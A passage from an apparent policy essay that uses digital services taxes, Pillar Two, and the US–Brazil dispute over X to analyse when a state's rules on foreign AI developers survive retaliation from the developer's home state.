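Other countries had mixed success resisting American pressure. Canada cancelled its digital services tax on 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. France kept its own 3% tax on certain online services. The French Constitutional Council upheld the tax in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Tax Alert*.

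In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X, and raised its tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50%. Trump's main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but he also cited orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to American social media companies. The court still convicted Bolsonaro in September. By the end of the year, the United States had lifted the sanctions on the judge and removed the extra tariff from coffee, beef and some other foods.

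### When an outside rule survives

Rules seem to last longer when they are closely tied to activity in the state that made them. Domestic top-up taxes survived American pressure, while the rule taxing profits made elsewhere gave way. The EU likewise kept charging airlines for flights within Europe after it stopped charging for the full length of flights from other continents. A rule about a model used in B is therefore more likely to last than one about a model the developer keeps in H.

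A local link doesn't protect a state from retaliation if the state depends heavily on the home state's market. Canada was taxing revenue from its own users, but it sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States. Brazil sends only about an eighth of its exports there. The EU negotiates tariffs for all its members, so France doesn't have to negotiate alone.

Broad support also does not guarantee that a rule will hold. More than 140 jurisdictions had agreed to Pillar Two, but the United States got an exemption. A rule that is hard to repeal can still be weakened. The EU can amend its Pillar Two directive only by unanimous vote, but Mondaq reports that the Commission found a way to implement the exemption within the existing framework. Trager and colleagues hope that automatic trade bans would make certification robust, but governments could probably find similar exceptions for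 a country whose goods they needed.

B is badly placed to withstand retaliation. It expects to gain $1 million a year from the precautions. If its exporters earn $1 billion a year in H, a tariff that cost them 0.1% of that would cancel the gain. The precautions would cost H $150 million a year, so H could rationally spend up to that amount to make B give way. A coalition could compensate members that H singled out, but 40 states like B would gain only $40 million a year in total.

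An outside state's rules are more likely to succeed when the developer can comply cheaply, because it may do so before its home state gets involved. Moraes won his dispute with X in about six weeks, and the American sanctions came nine months later. B might therefore succeed in requiring a short outside test or accident reports, but probably not $400 million worth of precautions.

The prospects are also better if the home state is weak. If R is small, a coalition that includes the EU could pressure it much as the Financial Action Task Force pressures countries with weak banking controls, and R would have little to retaliate with. Outside states may therefore have more success stopping developers from escaping to places like R than changing the law in the United States or China.
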